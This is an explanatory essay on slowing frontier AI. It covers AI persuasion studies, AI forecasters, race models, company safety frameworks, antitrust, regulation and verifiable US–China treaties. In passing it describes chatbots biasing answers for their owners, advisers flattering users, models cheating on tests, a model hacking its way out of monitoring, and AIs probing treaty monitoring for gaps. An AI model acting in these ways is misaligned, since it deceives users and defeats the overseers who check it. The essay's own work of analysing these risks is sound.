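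However, a later study shows that AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories, depending on its instructions. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Across three experiments with 2,724 Americans, a version without safeguards raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the ordinary version did almost as well. Participants rated the AI more favourably when it promoted the theory. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to spread false beliefs, but users have no way to see whether a developer has given that instruction.

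The companies ordered to stop in the secret halt also run the chatbots that people would ask about it. Schneier calls such services "double agents" because they appear to work for the user while also serving their owners. A company could bias its chatbot's answers without making it lie, for example by having it mention the regulator's past mistakes slightly more often than its successes.

### AI as fact-checker, forecaster and adviser

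MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI will improve public judgement by checking facts and arguments, forecasting events and giving wise advice. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* goes further, suggesting that if AI advisers reasoned well and people had good grounds to trust them, the advisers would recognise an uncontrolled intelligence explosion as dangerous and advise against it, and governments and companies could coordinate around that advice. The essay also describes how this could fail. Developers have an incentive to train away any concerns an AI has about AI development. An adviser may flatter its users instead of serving their long-term interests. And if different groups follow different advisers, cautious groups may hold back while others race ahead.

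*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw a set of news headlines, some with ChatGPT's verdict attached. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, yet its verdicts did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less, and when it was unsure about a false one, they believed it more. Checks by human fact-checkers did help. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but people won't learn when to rely on a model just because it is more accurate. And no fact-checker could have determined what caused Microsoft's outage, because the evidence was in Microsoft's own records.

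The case for trusting AI forecasts is stronger, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 2026). In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. A government that wants to know whether a rival will release a model by March can now reasonably consult an AI as well as an expert.

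One objection to relying on track records is that they take time to build. By the usual statistical standards, evaluators need about 1,100 answers from each adviser to distinguish one that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 75% of the time. If the questions take a year to resolve, the developer will have replaced the model before anyone knows how good it was. Evaluators can shorten the wait by asking thousands of questions that resolve within weeks. They can also keep records for a developer's whole series of models, assuming that a good forecaster's successor will be good too. That assumption is fairly safe for skill but much less safe for honesty, which one round of training could change.

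A good forecasting record may also not extend to the questions people most want answered. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity in which "superforecasters" with excellent records on short-term questions put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Specialists put it at 3%, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The superforecasters' record on AI itself turned out to be poor. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, and the specialists were not much better at 8.6%.

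AI may have the same weakness, since it improves most where its answers are easy to grade. The best response is to divide a contested question into parts that can be checked against events. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in 2100, but an adviser can predict whether the next model will cheat on a given test or whether a monitor will miss a planted attack. People could then give more weight to advisers who get these predictions right. They would still need judgement to apply those results to the larger question, where the advisers would have no track record.

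The third difficulty is circularity. If people cannot judge an AI adviser, they may ask a second AI whether the first is reliable, and then need a third to vouch for the second. People rely on human experts in a similar way. Patients trust a surgeon because a medical board does, though few patients have examined the board. The chain is sound if it ends in something ordinary people can check, such as how many patients survive. For AI advisers, that could be how accurate their past forecasts were, or how many errors they find in documents where people have secretly planted some. However, planted errors test only for mistakes that people can think of.

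A regulator that halts companies' work because of secret evidence of danger could let AIs from several developers read the evidence in a sealed system, then publish each AI's verdict. People who distrust both the regulator and the AIs would be no more convinced. They would find it hardest to dismiss a verdict that the danger was real if it came from a halted company's own model.

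## Whether companies and governments can hold development back

Believing a warning is of little use unless somebody then stops development or can make others stop. Carlsmith describes two ways a company can exercise this capability restraint. It can "burn a lead", using its head start for safety work, or it can drop out of the race and let others pass. Several developers can also slow down together. A state can impose restraint by law, for instance by forbidding a company to release a model until an independent body has approved its safety case.

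A company can hold back only for as long as its lead lasts, and leads are short. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) summarises an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

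A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Each team chooses the level of safety that serves it best given what the others choose (a Nash equilibrium).

Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1. If neither knows any capability, including its own, both choose

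s = µ / (e·n) = 1/2,

because below that level the extra chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses

s = c / (e·n − e + 1) = c/2.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

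If the two teams' capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows either capability, 60% when each knows only its own, and 80% when both know both. If the second team's capability is 0.2 instead, the 80% figure falls to 40%, because a team with a long lead can be careful and still win. The table averages over all the capabilities that two teams might have.

| Setting | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Both know both |
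|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 (skill matters more) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 (less enmity) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. When there is less enmity, though, it is safer for both teams to know everything than for each to know only its own position. More competitors usually increase the danger too. With five teams, the figures in the first row rise to 80%, 83% and 83%.

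These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first team to finish takes everything, no regulator exists, and precautions never make a product better. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, so it gives a reason to keep rivals from learning how fast a company is moving, but no reason to hide evidence of danger. METR's assessment of Anthropic contained both kinds of information, which makes it hard to publish one without the other.

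Carlsmith thinks people too readily assume that rushing benefits a developer no matter what its rival does. In one of his examples, the chance of extinction is 50% if you rush and build superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. Suppose, using invented values, that survival is worth 1 to you if you lead the resulting world, 0.5 if your rival leads it, and 0.75 if you share it. If your rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 to you and holding back is worth about 0.68. If your rival rushes, holding back is worth 0.2 and rushing too is worth 0.35, assuming you are equally likely to win. You do best by doing what your rival does, so two developers who expect each other to hold back can both do so. But a developer that doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless.

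### What the companies promised

The leading companies have written their own rules for stopping, called safety frameworks. A framework lists dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and specifies the safeguards a company must have in place once a model crosses it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, which also requires them during development.

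Companies' safety promises have become weaker as competition has grown. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy now separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, of which the company writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

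In its defence, Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. That is plausible when leads are short, but it also means the promise would not hold in a close race, which is when the race model predicts the most danger. A promise to stop if named rivals also stop would be more useful, because it would give each company a reason to expect restraint from the others.

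Thresholds have still had some effect. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). It paused some internal work on the model to add stricter safeguards (The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists more secure research environments and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning among the changes. Fortune (2026) describes new tools that alert staff to worrying activity within 30 minutes and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. No law required OpenAI to do any of this, but OpenAI also decided for itself how close the model was to the threshold and how much work to stop.

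A dispute arose the same month about who at OpenAI makes such judgements. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* without first asking OpenAI for comment, then added the company's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

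The two accounts contradict each other on whether the team still exists, but both describe senior staff who each handle one kind of risk. That arrangement could put expertise closer to the work, but it could also leave nobody with time to notice a danger that combines several areas, such as a model that uses hacking to escape monitoring while it improves itself. A head of safety could prevent this, but only with the authority to delay a release, and OpenAI does not mention such authority in its reply.

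### What happened after Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of improvement, whether it has happened or Anthropic only expects it, so that one year brings the progress that would otherwise have taken two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

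On 9 November 2026 Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. A threshold that depends on expectations has a clear advantage, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after it has happened. Anthropic had admitted on 2 November that it had missed a significant acceleration in this way before. However, outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind the decision.

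Crossing the threshold did not trigger a pause, because the policy doesn't call for one. The policy calls for recording critical development work and using AI to search the records for threats from staff or AI systems, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything". Anthropic also plans more security research and systematic tests of alignment. It aimed to find ways around its own safeguards more effectively than all the participants in its public bug-bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met a version of that goal, for its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, on 6 October, nearly three months early. The company meets some voluntary targets, but meeting this one did not require it to slow down.

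Twenty days later, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic was slowing development. It had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and would delay it further if its safety work was not ready. During the delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei presents these measures as voluntary first steps towards the law he wants.

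In the best-known pledge, Anthropic commits to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six waits of the length Amodei recommends would total 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter because staff and older models would keep working during each wait. Still, the newest model can do safety research while it is barred from capability research, which gives safety research the kind of head start that the plan to use AI for safety needs.

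The six-week delay to training matters more, but it is also small compared with the trend. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 27% in six weeks.

Whether Anthropic would accept a longer delay depends largely on who controls it. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot force the company to speed up, but they can sell their shares, and the business plan depends on speed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. The shares rose about 8% on the morning Amodei published the essay, so investors did not obviously punish the delay, though one morning's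 trading is weak evidence.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

Companies that would each lose too much by stopping alone could agree to stop together, but American antitrust law makes them wary of such agreements. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to release fewer or weaker products could look like one. Good motives are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against members bidding against each other on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that only Congress could decide competition was too dangerous.

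Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement. Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement because American courts require more than similar conduct. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. But even a weak case costs money and gives lawyers a reason to keep executives from meeting.

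Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) nevertheless opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. There is some precedent for their caution. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using an agreement to develop pollution-control equipment together as cover for a conspiracy to delay it, and the carmakers settled. An AI exemption could similarly protect companies that agreed to hold back an expensive safeguard. Guidance has worked for the narrower problem of sharing information about cyber threats, which the federal antitrust agencies announced in 2014 was unlikely to break the law. Similar guidance could cover incident reports and test methods, but a joint halt to training would probably need the backing of a law or a government order.

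### What the American government can do

Both leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, say they want governments involved. In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single laboratory should decide the pace, and a day later Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At the time, the Trump administration was encouraging companies to police themselves on safety, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

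An executive order that month told federal agencies to develop a classified way to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government confidential access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that is sceptical of pausing AI, notes that supporters of market-led development welcomed the scheme because it was voluntary.

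Government oversight of model releases did not stay entirely voluntary. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this is a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

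The episode shows that the government can stop a model within days. It is much harder to tell whether it stops the right models. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test could help people who want to build weapons. But a company that doesn't know the standard cannot prepare for it, and its rivals cannot tell a safety decision from a political favour.

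Congress has not yet replaced this arrangement with a law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with the rules already in force.

| Measure | Status | Main demands on developers | Power to block a model |
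|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure models, report serious incidents | Yes, on the EU market |
| California's transparency act | In force | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | No |
| June 2026 executive order | In force | None, since early access is voluntary | No, though export controls have served |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Proposed | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes |
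| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Proposed | Approval before release of an advanced model | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Yes, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The European rules on the most powerful general models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. But companies do not need approval before release, and the obligations apply mainly to models on the European market. A model that a company uses only for its own research may fall outside them, even if that research speeds up development of the next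 model.

California's act makes a company's voluntary framework binding, but the company may rewrite the framework, even to weaken it, if it publishes the change and its reasons.

Amodei's outline for a federal law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit AI self-improvement and the general pace of development. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but rejects the outline's assumption that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If that assumption is wrong, a law that only extends Anthropic's present practices to its rivals would not be enough.

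### Institutions that run at the old speed

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later, in mid-2028. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, models could by then handle tasks about 23 times as long as those legislators had in mind when they voted.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the scientific and technical progress of the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years, while people still think and negotiate at their usual speed. The six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test would shrink to about eight months. Governments took until 23 years after that test to open the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. At ten times the pace of invention, 230 years' worth of new technology would arrive in the same 23 years.

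Amodei made a similar complaint in June about a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" facing risks that compound quickly. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models after three days partly counters this. An official with existing powers can act fast, but the hearings, published standards, appeals and other processes that make such power accountable take time. A government that waits for an emergency will therefore tend to act in secret and under old laws meant for other purposes.

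Legislators can avoid some of the delay by writing rules in advance that take effect when a model crosses a threshold, much as company frameworks do. They would not need to predict when the danger will arrive, but they would need to define it well. A threshold based on computing power, for example, may miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently. If regulators had reliable AI advisers, they could also use them to read safety cases and test models faster.

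### The case against holding back

Even a perfectly run slowdown would delay whatever good a safe superintelligence would do. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, limited to people alive today. About 0.75% of them die each year, so if superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than that to be worthwhile. Bostrom concludes that a delay of a few years might be worth it, but a decade or more generally would not. How fast the risk falls matters most, even if it starts at 99%.

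Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and safety research halves it each year. The risk falls by 10 percentage points in the first year of delay, then by 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and by only about 0.6 in the fifth, which is too little to make that year worthwhile for people alive today. Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe but little if superintelligence arrived a few years later. For them, the main danger in waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys civilisation first. He puts that risk at about 0.1% a year for illustration, and by that standard delay is worthwhile for seven years. If no safety research happens during the pause, even the first year does more harm than good.

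A second objection is that restraint concentrates power. Carlsmith worries about this mainly when governments merge AI development into one project, or when one country enforces a slowdown on everyone else. He is less concerned about an ordinary national regulator, because an agency can approve aircraft without building or owning any. That comparison is reassuring only if public rules bind the regulator. An administration that can withdraw a company's best product under a secret standard has great power over that company, even if it never builds an AI.

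Careful countries can also lose their lead by holding back. If democracies slow down and authoritarian states do not, the authoritarian states could gain lasting military and economic dominance. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. Better algorithms limit how long a partial slowdown can last. According to a 2024 estimate, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow this progress by leaving less computing power for experiments, while automated research might speed it up.

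Carlsmith thinks people should build the ability to slow down now and decide when to use it based on evidence as it arrives. He considers pauses of a few years achievable if political will grows, and thinks the first years would be the most valuable because the easiest safety research comes first. He would rather have conditions that apply at every new level of capability than a single long pause after which the race resumes. He also opposes giving up technical safety work to campaign for restraint, and accepts that the downsides of restraint could sometimes outweigh the benefits even while a serious risk remains.

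He is most hopeful about national law, though still fairly pessimistic. A government can require every company within its borders to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, so that careful companies don't lose to careless domestic competitors. It cannot impose this requirement on companies abroad, and any company that objects to a strict law can cite those foreign competitors as a reason against it.

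## Whether rival states could verify a slowdown without trusting each other

National law stops at the border, and most of the leading AI developers are in two rival countries, the United States and China. Each government will hold its own companies back only if it can catch the other cheating early enough to respond. Let D be the time it takes to detect a violation, R the time it takes to respond, and T the time a cheater needs to gain an advantage that nobody can reverse. Joining an agreement is safe only if

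D + R < T.

Better inspections shorten D, and a penalty prepared in advance shortens R. Limiting a cheater's resources lengthens T, which makes even mediocre inspections useful. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a secret project. Their chance of finding it within three years is 1 − 0.9^36, or about 98%, but a project that needs only one month has a 90% chance of finishing undetected.

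In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed one agreement that limited missile launchers and another that banned biological weapons. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and both broadly kept to the limits. The ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to build a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. A slowdown in AI would have to cover both chips, which can be counted like silos, and algorithms, which are even easier to hide than biological weapons.

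### What inspectors can count

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres do only what their owners say, and that nobody has undeclared ones. Chips help with both tasks. Few companies can design advanced AI chips and few factories can make them, so inspectors could count new ones as they leave the factory. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much power. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling. A thousand need less than one megawatt, so their power use could be mistaken for an ordinary factory's.

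A thousand chips can still do a lot of computation if they run for long enough. An H100 running at about 40% of its top speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁴ operations therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, equivalent to 29,000 chips running for a day or 1,000 chips running for about a month.

Inside a declared data centre, inspectors mainly need to know whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. The traffic on the cables differs between the two, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the logged work and compare the answers. Some equipment for these checks is already in development. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* lists a "compute verifier" from the firm Amodo Design.

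None of these methods can detect a new idea, which a researcher can carry out of the building in their head.

### A treaty that stops training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's design for a halt that could last decades. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models. The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations, and European law presumes systemic risk only at ten times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

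A fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a legal training run after two years could match one that would have needed eight times the limit at the start. The treaty would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would enforce this ban through interviews and whistleblowers.

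The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, and each would check compliance for itself. To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, power data and surprise inspections. They would impose sanctions and export controls on countries that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt those countries' AI projects. Scher and colleagues think this is necessary because an American pause alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead, expose sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

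A limit on AI training is much easier to verify than a ban on AI research. Soviet scientists, for example, kept most of their biological weapons programme secret for about 15 years, until a senior scientist defected in 1989. A government that depends on whistleblowers may take a very long time to detect banned research.

### A treaty that keeps AI moving

The best-known alternative is to slow AI down without stopping it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes the United States and China delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. It calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

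Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments first take joint control of new chips by stationing auditors at the factories and allowing shipments only to licensed customers. They then trace existing chips, most of which sit in enormous data centres, and use customer records to find the rest. The plan estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them. Finally, each country moves its chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where the other country's auditors can check the work. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready.

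While the chips are monitored, both governments raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Guards, searches and limited data connections keep these systems inside their data centres, and people use the systems to work on alignment before anyone builds something smarter.

The plan assumes that each side hides as many chips as it can. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation by the plan's authors that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so T would be long enough for slow inspections to work. One author puts the chance that a secret project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at about 10%, and the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then at about 50%. By these estimates, politics is a greater threat to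 the plan than hidden chips. Alexander mentions that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

Smuggling gives some reason to doubt the 98.5% figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Although American officials were trying to stop this trade, outsiders still can't estimate its size to within a factor of five.

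But chips that have already been smuggled become a smaller share of the world's total as factories make more. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. Even if every smuggled chip stayed hidden and still worked, they would make up 0.3% of that total by the median estimate and 0.8% by the highest. The 98.5% is therefore less demanding than it sounds, provided that production grows as fast as the scenario projects and that inspectors reach the factories before many new chips go missing.

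The hidden share would still be large in absolute terms. At the scenario's 2029 total, 1.5% is three million H100-equivalents, which together could finish a training run at MIRI's upper limit in about 15 minutes. The two designs can both be reasonable only if they are meant for different levels of danger. MIRI wants the limit set well below present systems, while Plan A allows much more powerful ones and relies on staying far ahead of any secret project.

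### How much should leave the data centre

The two governments would also have to decide who may see the research. The plan compares four arrangements and estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under the first three.

| Arrangement | What leaves the research data centre | Algorithms leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, methods and results, to everyone; model weights only to the data centres that serve users | 67% |
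| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved and redacted; weights to the data centres that serve users; researchers, who may come and go | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only weights, to the data centres that serve users; researchers and auditors stay inside | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nothing new, because large-scale AI research stops | Does not apply |

The paper presents these percentages as very rough placeholders until security experts can provide better ones. Total transparency would not leak everything, because some datasets and settings stay secret. Filtered transparency would still leak a lot, because researchers take home what they have learned. Cutting leaks to 14% would mean confining scientists on site without contact with the outside world, and people outside would have to take the auditors' word for what happened there.

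One proposal favours total transparency. Anyone could buy computing time in a research data centre, run experiments on half-trained models and read the results of other people's experiments. A public log would record everything that went in or out, which would also make it easier to tell a genuine leak from a forgery. To prevent theft of the model weights, the data centre would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. Astral Codex Ten claims that stealing a model over the network would then take decades. That is true for a model of several hundred terabytes, but a one-terabyte model would take less than 12 days using the whole connection. Protecting smaller models would depend on someone noticing the theft in the public log.

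Publishing AI research would mainly improve judgements about whether new methods are too dangerous. If research stays secret, the officials who must decide can consult only people who have seen it, most of whom work for the companies that want to use it. If it is public, academics and rival companies can look for mistakes too. Publication would also weaken the motive to race. A company might fear that a competitor will develop AI that reasons in a form people can't read, and so try to develop it first. If research were public, the company could see that competitors weren't working on this in secret, and it would gain little by going first because they could copy the method at once.

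A METR evaluator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes how hard it is to assess AI companies without full transparency. For a report on risks at these companies, METR had to justify each question in advance by its link to misalignment, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process. Lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss them. A friend of the evaluator compared this to auditing a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. The evaluator would welcome total transparency but expects to settle for less, because full disclosure would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead in AI.

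The cost of publication depends on how much there is to leak. Take a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips that makes no discoveries of its own. Suppose legal researchers make algorithms 100 times more efficient during the deal, and a share f of that progress leaks, counted in factors of ten. The secret project's effective computing power, compared with the whole world's at the start, becomes

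0.015 × 100^f.

The figure is 33% under total transparency, 13% under filtered transparency and 3% under algorithmic security. If legal researchers make algorithms only ten times more efficient, it is 7% even under total transparency. Slowing the research therefore protects more than filtering it, and the paper's plan relies mainly on slowing it. AI would improve through more chips, which a secret project can't copy, and regulators would ban many new algorithms.

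Total transparency has other drawbacks, some of which the plan lists. Companies might avoid research that could make their models look bad, because they could no longer hide the results. Publication might also fail to slow anyone down, since scientists like to publish and a company that had to keep its methods secret might find it harder to hire them. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, a podcast host reported that one author, Romeo, had found this argument compelling and conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

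The choice depends on whether bad regulation or secret projects are the greater danger, and the paper treats bad regulation as the greater one. Its leakage figures support its case against filtered transparency, which gives up most public scrutiny but prevents less than a third of leaks. Its case against algorithmic security is weaker and relies on the belief that such secrecy would be extremely hard to achieve.

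### What happens if the deal breaks

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that Plan A would make a breakdown of the deal much more dangerous, because it holds software back while the stock of chips grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheater could also start using every banned algorithm at once.

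The real speed-up is probably smaller than these figures, because an experiment that has to run for a week still takes a week. But even a much smaller speed-up would shorten T drastically, and inspectors who take a month to confirm a violation would be too slow to be of use.

One proposed answer to this problem is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would stop working if they stopped receiving coded messages from China. China would put its own data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country detected cheating, it would destroy the other's chips.

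Davidson doubts that either country could detect cheating within days if the cheater had millions of expert-level AIs looking for gaps in the monitoring. He worries even more that a country that detected cheating would not act. The arrangement works only if the victim is willing to attack and lose its own data centres in return, whereas nuclear deterrence works without an attack because each side expects to suffer if it launches one. The victim would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy. If its president took a few days to decide, it might already be too late.

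One fix Davidson suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would shorten R to minutes, but it would also remove the person who might notice a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm.

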